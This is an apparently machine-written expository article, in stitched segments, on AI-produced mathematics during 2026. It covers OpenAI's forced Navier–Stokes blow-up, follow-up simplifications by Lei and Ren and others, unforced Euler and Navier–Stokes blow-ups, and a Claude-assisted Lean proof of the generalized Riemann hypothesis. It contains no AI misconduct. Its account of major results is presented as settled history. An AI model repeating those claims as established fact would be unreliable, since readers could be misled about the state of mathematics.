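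In June, in a passage that Willison quotes, Tao described a future of "big mathematics" in which people would do the creative parts and AI would do most of the technical work. The October release nearly reversed those roles, leaving people to check, interpret and rewrite arguments that a model had found. Signal Desk reports that The Verge spoke to more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". The advisory group called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work.

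Journals would struggle to do that work in the usual way. One referee spending a month on each manuscript would need 60 years to check them all. OpenAI posted the manuscripts on GitHub instead of using journals or preprint servers such as arXiv. There it can post corrections while keeping every earlier version public. It says it is looking for an alternative hosted by the mathematical community, and that it will fund workshops and conferences on major AI results.

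People already seem able to build on such results. By August, OpenAI had listed five papers by other researchers that followed from its spring disproof of the Erdős conjecture, including one that disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), expected it to take months to find out whether the October manuscripts contain new ideas or mostly combine known techniques. The zeta paper may do some of each. It introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

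### Whether Navier–Stokes was an isolated success

Even if every manuscript without a Lean proof were wrong, the same model would still have produced hundreds of formally checked results within about five weeks of the start of its training. The results are also not confined to counterexamples, where a machine that can try many constructions might have an advantage. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples.

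The model still failed on most problems, producing publishable results on about 9 per cent of those it tried. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims a full solution in 63 per cent of those results, so the rate of complete solutions is nearer 6 per cent. An earlier OpenAI announcement had put the success rate at 45 per cent, perhaps because the problems were easier. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The upper figure is comparable to the cost of the Navier–Stokes search.

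Given the low cost per result, Navier–Stokes may not have needed 10,000 agents. The model was still in training in September, so a single agent in October may have been more capable than any of the agents that found the vortex. OpenAI could test this by giving the problem to one agent with no access to anything written about the proof, although the model's training data might contain the answer if it includes material from after 8 September.

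The hardest problems seem to have needed more than one prompt and three hours. None of the October manuscripts fully solved another Millennium problem. Two of those that came closest were the zeta result and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. They were also the only two results that OpenAI said it had obtained outside its standard procedure.

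## What mathematicians learned from the proof, September to November 2026

Terence Tao had feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of further ideas. Within twelve weeks of OpenAI's announcement, specialists had explained the proof at length, replaced large parts of it with simpler arguments, and proved new theorems about why this kind of blow-up needs a force.

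### Lei and Ren's account and their simpler proof

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published the most thorough reading of the proof. Part I, from September, covers the vortex, and Part II, from November, covers the pulses and the corrections. They call OpenAI's work "a major advance" and claim no original contribution. Their aim was a "readable and accessible" version. The two parts run to at least 280 pages, compared with about 165 for OpenAI's paper, partly because Lei and Ren write out the calculations in full. They also added a linear model of the core that explains some of OpenAI's choices, such as the form of the axial velocity near the centre.

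On 27 November they released a self-contained proof of the same theorem, with a main text of under 120 pages.

| | OpenAI, September | Lei and Ren, 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Outer flow | Swirl only | Swirl and axial flow together |
| Errors in the axisymmetric flow | An infinite series of corrections makes them vanish to every order | A finite construction leaves none |
| Errors from the pulses | Repeated cycles, then an infinite sum | One fixed-point problem for each small range of scales |

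Changing the outer flow lets Lei and Ren remove a band of strong axial flow, a steep drop in the swirl and a "waiting" stretch from OpenAI's construction. On each horizontal plane, the integral of the squared axial speed minus half the squared swirl speed has to be zero. OpenAI's outer flow has only swirl, so it contributes a negative amount, which the band offsets closer to the axis. The drop and the waiting stretch follow the band, and OpenAI tunes the length of the waiting stretch to match another integral. Lei and Ren let the outer fluid move along the axis too, at about 0.71 (1/√2) times its swirl speed, so that it contributes nothing to the first integral. A slightly higher ratio gives a small positive amount that they can adjust.

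The axial motion also helps the pulses, which can grow only where the shear measure κ exceeds 2. In a vortex whose swirl falls off as 1/r, κ is exactly 2. Adding axial flow at 0.71 times the swirl raises κ to 2.25.

The second change concerns the correction cycles. Instead of making a correction, computing the new error and starting again, Lei and Ren look for a correction that already accounts for the errors it will cause. Their equation has the form

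g = f + Eg + B(g, g),

where g is the unknown, f is the error to remove, and the other two terms are the new errors that g creates. The equation x = 0.1 + x² is a simple analogue. Starting from 0 and repeatedly inserting the last value gives 0.1, 0.11, 0.1121 and so on, approaching 0.1127. This works because each step shrinks the remaining difference. A standard theorem guarantees the limit whenever a map shrinks differences in this way, so nobody has to follow thousands of cycles one by one.

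Lei and Ren's map does not shrink differences at first, because each use loses a fixed number of derivatives. So they discard all frequencies above a limit K, after which a derivative can enlarge a function by a factor of at most about K. For example, if the map gains a factor of q^0.1 and loses five derivatives, setting K to q^(−0.01) leaves a net gain of q^0.05, which still tends to zero at the blow-up. They solve the truncated problem separately on overlapping windows, each covering a few neighbouring scales, and then show that the small mismatches between windows leave the force smooth.

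Matching the five integrals and combining two families of pulses were probably the ideas most worth learning from the original proof, because the people who knew it best rebuilt much of the rest and still needed both.

### Restarting the flow with a tiny force

Lei and Ren also proved a result relevant to the complaint that the force causes the blow-up. For any positive number ε, there is a smooth, non-zero starting flow that blows up under a smooth force whose size stays below ε.

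To get it, they take the flow a short time s before the blow-up as the starting flow, then use the scaling symmetry of the equations to stretch the remaining time to one unit. With s = 1/10,000, the stretched flow is 100 times as wide and moves at 1/100 of the speed, and the force is a million times weaker. At the start, the core is about one unit wide and already spinning.

That could look like a mere change of units, since any force becomes weaker when one stretches the flow. Lei and Ren therefore bound a second quantity as well,

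(∫ (∫|f|² dx)^(2/3) dt)^(3/4),

which does not change under the scaling. It becomes small for a better reason, which is that only the force from the last s units of time now counts. It falls at least as fast as s^(3/4), or by a factor of 1,000 in the example.

If "work" means energy, the result answers the complaint, because the starting flow already holds nearly all the energy and the share that the force adds afterwards tends to zero with s. But the blow-up might still need the force. In OpenAI's construction, a very weak force starts the pulses and the vortex amplifies them, so removing even a tiny force could have a large effect. The restart would work for any blow-up under a bounded, smooth force, so it doesn't show whether this vortex could blow up without one. Mathematicians also can't get an unforced blow-up simply by letting ε tend to zero, because each smaller force comes with a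 different and wider starting flow.

Constantin and colleagues mention a comparable case in a shell model, a simplified system that keeps only one number for each scale of the flow. Palasek proved that this model blows up under a smooth force that fades to zero at the blow-up. Palasek also states that the blow-up requires the force in the range corresponding to three dimensions, but has not yet published a proof.

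*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) notes that a force that is the gradient of a potential, like gravity in a closed tank, leaves a resting fluid at rest because pressure cancels it. The paper also places copies of a forced blow-up in any finite number of separate balls. The fluid can fill a periodic box or a container with zero velocity at its walls, since the copies stay away from the walls.

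### Why this construction needs its force

In their September paper, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol ask how special the force has to be. OpenAI's force is smooth. Being analytic is a stricter condition, which requires a function to equal its Taylor series near each point. For example, the function e^(−1/x²), set to 0 at x = 0, is smooth but not analytic. All its derivatives at 0 are zero, so its Taylor series there is zero, but the function is positive everywhere else.

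Their theorem concerns a flow that is smooth before a final time, has finite energy, and meets four conditions near a point (τ is again the time left):

- The force and its first two spatial derivatives stay bounded up to the final time.
- At each earlier time, the force is analytic in space.
- Averaged around the axis, the radial speed is at most Cτ^(−1/2) and the other two components are at most Cτ^(−1/2−h), for some constant C and some h between 0 and 1/2. Matching bounds hold for their first and second derivatives.
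- At each earlier time, the flow is exactly axisymmetric in some ball around the point. The ball can shrink at any rate.

The conclusion is that the velocity stays bounded near that point, so there is no blow-up.

The velocity is analytic in space when the force is analytic, as it is when there is no force. The symmetry in the small ball therefore extends to the whole flow, which rules out a blow-up with these growth rates.

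OpenAI's flow blows up and meets every condition of the theorem except the one about an analytic force, so its force cannot be analytic near the blow-up. Zero is an analytic function, so mathematicians cannot remove the force and keep the rest of the design. Faster growth would not avoid this either, because the theorem covers every h up to 1/2 and OpenAI uses an h below 1/100. An unforced blow-up needs either a core that is not exactly axisymmetric or different growth rates.

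Constantin and colleagues also show that the flow can blow up only if its asymmetric part, or one of that part's first three derivatives, becomes unbounded. This holds even when the force is not analytic.

They left open whether a symmetric force would also rule out a blow-up of this kind. A month later Ingimarson, Kukavica and Xu (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric Navier-Stokes flows*, proved that it does. Their condition is on the curl of the force, which is unaffected by any part of the force that pressure can cancel. If the curl is unchanged by every rotation about the axis, and the other conditions hold, the velocity stays bounded. They compare the flow with a rotated copy of itself. The difference obeys a linear equation with no force, and it is zero in the core. By a theorem Fabre proved in 1996, the difference must then be zero everywhere.

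So OpenAI's force has to push unevenly around the axis, because under a symmetric push the fluid cannot break the symmetry by itself as long as its core stays exactly symmetric. This answers the complaint about the force more specifically than the restart result does. The force can be extremely weak, but this blow-up would not happen without its asymmetry.

### Zhang's theorem and its correction

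*On a Potential Type II Singular Model of the Navier Stokes Equations* (Zhang, 2026) appeared on 19 November and seemed to come close to contradicting OpenAI's result. It considered flows with an axisymmetric main part and a smaller part that varies around the axis. If such a flow meets five conditions, no smooth, bounded force can make it blow up in the way OpenAI's does. Zhang compared the conditions with OpenAI's paper one at a time and thought most of them probably held. But Zhang had not finished reading OpenAI's paper and wrote, "we do not pretend to have found a counter example".

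The next day Ren asked about one condition, which limits how fast the smaller part can change around the axis. Zhang checked and found that OpenAI's flow breaks it. A pulse has a height of about q^(h/2) relative to the main swirl, where q is comparable to the time left, and it has about q^(−h/2) crests around the ring. Its slope with respect to the angle is therefore about 1, ignoring logarithms. The condition allows only a constant times the distance from the axis, which is about 0.001 when q is a millionth.

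Zhang added a section explaining this and proved a modified theorem without that condition. Nobody has checked whether OpenAI's flow meets the one remaining requirement, that certain derivatives of the smaller part tend to zero in the zoomed coordinates. It probably fails this one too, because *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) estimates that the velocity gradient in the pulses is of the same order as in the core, again up to logarithms. If that estimate is right, the derivatives do not tend to zero. Lean has checked OpenAI's theorem, so if Zhang's theorem is also correct, OpenAI's flow must break at least one of the conditions in Zhang's theorem.

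Zhang's paper still helps to explain the construction. In April 2026, Zhang proved that an unforced axisymmetric flow stays smooth if its inward speed is at most C/√τ and its initial angular momentum is bounded. The core of OpenAI's vortex meets that limit on inward speed, and Zhang concluded that the blow-up mechanism must be "very delicate".

### What was new, and how readable it was

The specialists recognised many known techniques in the proof. Constantin and colleagues point out that OpenAI itself names two earlier research programmes. In the first, Lifschitz and Hameiri, and separately Friedlander and Vishik, worked out how to detect instability by following short waves as a background flow carries and distorts them. The second is convex integration, which uses fine oscillations to produce a required stress. De Lellis and Székelyhidi introduced it for fluids.

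Lei and Ren contrast OpenAI's pulses, which have to follow the dynamics of the vortex, with the waves of convex integration, which can be chosen more freely. Cheskidov and Luo, for instance, prescribed waves that are active only for short periods. The pulses allow less freedom but need almost no outside force. The main novelty seems to be combining the two programmes around a vortex shaped to suit the pulses. Zhang also credits the paper with "fresh ideas and valuable information".

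The follow-up papers also make up for the missing citations to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Constantin and colleagues describe the Madrid work on forced blow-up, as do Lei and Ren.

Even experts found the original proof hard to follow. Constantin and colleagues needed to know that the core is exactly axisymmetric, and had to deduce it from statements on several pages. They added a long appendix that gives page references for each property they used. More than two months after the announcement, Zhang could not find an explicit value for one of the exponents in the error estimates.

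OpenAI's paper was clear enough for an outsider to use. Ramani Duraiswami, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had solved a related problem about swirling flow between porous cylinders in 1998. He read the paper on 12 September and recognized the geometry. Working with Anthropic's Claude, he took four days to compute versions of the core and write *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*. None of the smooth vortices he tried met the sign condition for the pulses, which fits OpenAI's decision to add a fine ripple. He also proposed an experiment with a porous-walled chamber, where vapour bubbles on the axis would be one sign to look for. He found nothing to suggest that a laboratory flow could reach the blow-up mechanism itself.

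### How much the proof taught

These papers contain theorems that nobody had stated before September, some of which needed new methods. That is good evidence against the prediction that an AI solution would teach nothing. In *Regularity for axisymmetric Navier-Stokes with an Euler length* (2026), Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol studied flows in which friction disappears as one zooms in on the singular point. In OpenAI's vortex, only friction along the axis disappears, while friction across it remains. Their earlier argument failed for this case, so they proved a new comparison principle for equations with friction in only some directions. The resulting theorem about axisymmetric flows is useful independently of OpenAI's construction.

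The proof also made some older questions more concrete, such as whether Leray's weak solutions can continue in more than one way after a blow-up. *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation* (2026) calls this question "no longer hypothetical" for the forced Navier–Stokes equations. It shows that a solution of the Ginzburg–Landau equation, a simpler model of waves and patterns, can start smooth, form a singularity, and then continue in more than one way.

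Petrillo and Glimm argue in *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) that if AI systems can search for solutions on this scale, more of the value lies in specifying what to search for. They want to find an unforced flow that starts smooth and loses more energy than friction removes. This extra loss would imply a blow-up but isn't required for one. Whether such a flow exists remains open, even after Alpöge and Buckmaster announced an unforced blow-up in November. That blow-up is of Type I, and Petrillo and Glimm cite earlier theorems that rule out any extra loss at a first singularity of that type.

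However, Tao's fear was about the longer term, and twelve weeks is too short to tell whether he was right. Most of this work explains OpenAI's construction, simplifies it or shows the limits of what similar constructions can do. None of these papers uses the vortex and its pulses to prove blow-up for a different equation, which would be a stronger sign that the method can lead to new results. Mathematicians also relied on the written argument that OpenAI published. Lei and Ren could hardly have found two ideas worth keeping from the Lean code alone.

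Mathematicians are also changing how they do this work. Ingimarson and colleagues used ChatGPT to help with some of their arguments. Zhang used no AI, but said this was likely to be Zhang's last paper written without it.

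## The November 2026 proofs without an outside force, and the Riemann hypothesis

Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol had shown in September that OpenAI's vortex cannot blow up without an outside force, so an unforced blow-up needed a different flow. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used a different flow to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up unforced. The same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a new proof that the Euler equations can also blow up unforced, and Alpöge released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

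### Two proofs for the Euler equations

In September, OpenAI's agents had already proved that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force, in the run before their work on Navier–Stokes. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-time singularity formation for the three-dimensional Euler equations*, proved a similar theorem that describes the singularity more precisely.

| | OpenAI, September | Alpöge and colleagues, November |
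|---|---|---|
| Setting | All of space | A periodic box |
| Starting flow | Smooth, and zero outside a bounded region | Smooth and periodic |
| What becomes infinite | The greatest velocity gradient, and the time integral of the greatest vorticity | The time integrals of both, and the vorticity at the central point |
| What the theorem shows to stay finite | Nothing specific | The velocity everywhere, and all its spatial derivatives away from the central point |

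Both proofs build a chain of ever finer waves, using a type of wave that Craik and Criminale studied in the 1980s. Close to a point, a smooth flow is nearly linear, with velocity Dx for some matrix D. Craik and Criminale found that one can add a wave a·F(k·x), where F is a periodic function, to an exactly linear flow and still have an exact solution. The vector k gives the wave's frequency and the direction in which it varies, and the vector a gives its strength and the direction in which it moves the fluid. As in the forced Boussinesq proof, a is perpendicular to k, so the wave's self-interaction cancels. That leaves two ordinary differential equations for a and k.

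In the November paper, one link of the chain works roughly as follows:

1. The previous wave has left a strong shear of strength σ at the centre, on top of an older, weaker gradient ν. A new and much finer wave starts to grow there at the rate √(2ν(σ − ν)). With ν = 1 and σ = 201, the rate is 20.
2. The shear also turns the new wave, which eventually stops its growth. By then the wave has grown by a factor of at least e^(1/√ε), up to a constant, where ε is the ratio of another small component of the older gradient to ν. This is about 22,000 for ε = 0.01 and about 10^43 for ε = 0.0001.
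3. The turning leaves the wave in a position from which its own shear can amplify a successor, with a smaller ε than before. The successor then starts to grow.

The growth periods have a finite total length, so infinitely many of them fit in before the blow-up.

Stacking these waves is an older idea, which OpenAI credits to Fabijonas and Holm. OpenAI says Le Dizès and Leblanc found its flaw. A flow that contains a wave is no longer linear, so the next wave generally satisfies the equations only along the path of a single particle. Everywhere else it leaves an error, which nothing can absorb without an outside force. Correcting the error is also risky, because a flow that amplifies waves can also amplify corrections.

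Both proofs avoid this by choosing the correction's starting velocity so that every particle ends up, to first order, where it would have without the correction. A particle's displacement then obeys an equation like a spring's, with a stiffness that depends on how sharply the pressure curves. A spring of stiffness 1 that leaves its rest position returns to it only after a time π. So if the stiffness and the duration are both at most 1, requiring zero displacement at the start and end determines the correction and limits its size.

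Both teams use a lopsided wave, with a narrow, steep rise at the centre and a long, shallow fall elsewhere. The steep part amplifies the next wave, and the shallow part limits the stiffness. An ordinary sine wave falls as steeply as it rises, so the pressure would curve too sharply.

The two proofs are therefore closely related, but this does not show where the November authors got each step. A step could have come from OpenAI's paper, which had been public for ten weeks, or from the pair's own unreleased work, which Buckmaster had said in September suggested a path to unforced Euler.

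The two proofs differ most in how they handle errors. OpenAI's makes the flow exact at every stage. This takes more correction terms for waves of higher frequency k, but their number grows only as k^(0.000001), so a second term appears only when k has more than 300,000 digits. Alpöge and colleagues allow a small error at each stage, pass it on to the next, and show that only the limit is exact. Each round of correction shrinks the error by a factor of λ^(2/3), where λ is the wave's frequency, or 10,000 when λ is a million. Tao calls the November proof "human-readable". Both papers are about 55 pages long, so the difference in readability must come from the writing and organization. Both theorems have Lean proofs.

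### A flow that repeats itself

Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their paper, *Finite-time blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations*, on GitHub a day after Zhang wrote that nobody knew whether unforced solutions always stay smooth.

*Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) distinguishes two main ways to control a flow right up to a singularity. One is to find a self-similar profile, and the other is to build a cascade of layers, which gives control only at a sequence of separate scales. The Euler proofs use cascades. For Navier–Stokes, Tao says that Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate "discretely self-similar" solution and then proved that an exact one lies nearby. Their method is closer to the profile method, but the shape changes as one zooms in and repeats at fixed intervals.

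To see what this means, let τ be the time left before the blow-up and write

u(x, t) = τ^(−1/2) V(y, s), with y = x/√τ and s = log(1/τ).

If V does not depend on s, the flow is exactly self-similar. If V repeats whenever s increases by 2 log λ, the flow is discretely self-similar with ratio λ, so finding such a blow-up means finding a solution V that is periodic in s. For λ = 10, the flow can change shape in any way while the time left before the blow-up falls to a hundredth of its initial value, but at the end of that period it must be a copy of the initial flow, ten times smaller and ten times faster.

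### Room left by the earlier theorems

The theorems that rule out a blow-up with a fixed shape do not cover one whose shape repeats. According to the survey *Self-similar solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations* (2018), an exactly self-similar blow-up cannot satisfy the natural bound for such a flow, a speed of at most C/(|x| + √τ). The classic argument for fixed profiles uses a combination of speed and pressure that cannot peak inside the fluid. If the profile changes, the same calculation includes the pressure's rate of change, which has no fixed sign, and the argument fails.

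Mathematicians had excluded blow-up for discretely self-similar flows when the ratio λ is close to 1, meaning that the shape barely changes during a cycle. The survey reports no theorem that excludes it when λ is well above 1, even under extra assumptions.

The theorem of Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák also requires the integral of the cubed speed to grow without bound in the new flow. This can happen if each cycle leaves behind a shell of moving fluid in which the speed is roughly inversely proportional to the distance from the centre. Every shell adds the same amount to the integral, so after n cycles the total is about n times that amount.

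This flow cannot be axisymmetric. Since V is bounded and repeats, the blow-up is of Type I, and Chen, Strain and colleagues had proved that unforced axisymmetric flows cannot blow up this way.

### From a computed flow to a proof

Buckmaster had described the general method in a talk in July. The talk's abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon, credits interval arithmetic with "transforming numerical evidence into rigorous mathematical fact".

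A small example shows how an error bound can prove that an exact solution exists. Suppose one wants a solution of x² = 2 and a computer suggests 1.414. The residual is 1.414² − 2 = −0.000604. Now consider the map

T(x) = x − (x² − 2)/2.828,

which leaves x unchanged exactly when x² = 2. It moves 1.414 by only 0.00021. Between 1.413 and 1.415 it also shrinks the distance between any two points by a factor of more than 1,000. T therefore sends this whole interval into itself, and the same theorem about shrinking maps that Lei and Ren used guarantees exactly one solution there. The computer never finds √2. It only has to check a few inequalities, using interval arithmetic.

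For the fluid, a whole repeating flow takes the place of x. The residual must be small, and the map must shrink the difference between any two flows near the computed one. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) cites earlier computer-assisted proofs of this general type for steady and time-periodic Navier–Stokes flows. A computer can store only finitely many frequencies, so the rest need a separate estimate. Viscosity makes that estimate easier because it damps the highest frequencies most strongly.

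An exact repeating flow would not by itself answer the prize question, because its speed falls only like 1/|x| far from the centre, which gives it infinite energy. A proof must therefore cut the flow off at a distance and show that it still blows up. This is plausible because the cut recedes to infinity in zoomed coordinates. If some deviations grow instead of dying away, the proof must also tune the starting flow to cancel them.

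### Which alternatives the proof decides

According to Zhang, the starting flow is smooth and zero outside a bounded region, so it meets Fefferman's conditions. The proof therefore refutes Alternative A and gives a second proof of C.

OpenAI had already settled D. B is less clear, because it is about a periodic box and the result Zhang describes is about all of space. OpenAI could fit its forced flow inside a box unchanged, but an unforced flow spreads at once, even if the fluid at first moves only in a small region, because pressure acts at every distance. The singularity is so localized that a similar cutting argument might well carry it over to a box, but that is a further step.

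### Claude's part and the state of the paper

Zhang reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote that Claude was able to prove the theorem under their guidance. They claim a smaller role than they did in September, when they described taking ideas from one model session to the next and spending weeks on rewriting. Tao makes a similar distinction in his summary, saying that three people "have written" the proof in the Euler paper with heavy AI assistance, while Alpöge and Buckmaster "have generated" the one for Navier–Stokes.

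"Guidance" could mean anything from choosing the problem to designing the computation. The strategy, at least, need not have come from Claude. Tao calls it one of the expected paths to the result, and Buckmaster had been computing self-similar profiles since 2022.

Tao found the paper "technically human-readable" and its strategy broadly clear, but thought it needed more work to become a properly written proof. Zhang notes that the paper describes only part of the argument and that a Lean verification accompanies it.

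### What changes without the force

| | OpenAI's vortex | Alpöge and Buckmaster's flow |
|---|---|---|
| Outside force | Smooth, and necessary right up to the blow-up | None |
| Start | Fluid at rest | Fluid already moving in a bounded region |
| Shape as it shrinks | A column that slowly becomes more slender | Returns to the same shape at fixed ratios of scale |
| Greatest speed | Grows like τ^(−1/2−h) (Type II) | At most a constant times τ^(−1/2) (Type I) |
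| Symmetry about an axis | Exact in the core, broken in the annulus | Impossible |
| Origin of the main flow | Exact formulas and power series | Numerical computation |

The proofs matter mainly because they answer the question most specialists had been asking. They show that a fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force, so blowup does not require a specially designed one.

OpenAI's vortex can be described in words, from the inflow that spins it up to the pulses that carry momentum across the annulus. But a computed cycle can establish that a blow-up exists without giving much idea of why, at least until somebody studies the cycle. Lei and Ren still thought the forced proof worth simplifying, and released their simpler version a week after the unforced proof.

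The forced proof seems to have contributed little to the unforced mechanism. Tao's summary doesn't mention a collapsing column, pulses, or the layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The absence of their layers weakens their case for a share of any prize for this proof. OpenAI's success may have helped indirectly, by showing that current models could handle the full Navier–Stokes equations.

### The Riemann hypothesis

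OpenAI's October manuscript had made progress toward the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. There are about 37.6 billion primes below 10^12, and the hypothesis limits the error of the standard estimate to about 1.1 million. The generalized form that Alpöge proved extends the claim to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes divide into classes such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

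Alpöge, a number theorist, found the proof with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's account that the proof took months of repeated work with expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results took one prompt. Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading 250,000 pages at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 520 days.

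The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day and declared "full confidence" in it, in a statement that Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran separate checks on the whole release. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four results from 21 November:

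- All 175,187 files compile.
- The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Lean's kernel accepted every file again in a replay.
- A second kernel, which other programmers wrote independently, accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million declarations that the theorems need.

He also explains why the five formal statements mean what mathematicians mean by the two hypotheses.

On the same day, according to Torres, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

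Mathematicians have come to understand Alpöge's proof more slowly. From a very early look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta Magazine, said it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

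Rubinstein has gone further and written a 265-page working guide for the zeta function, with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves using published theorems, and one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to 13 separate hypotheses in classical language, none of which it fully proves. Readers can follow the last part of the argument, but they still have to rely on the Lean code for the 13 hypotheses.

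A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. The same day, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that a complete human explanation was still missing. Torres also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the ideas will take years.
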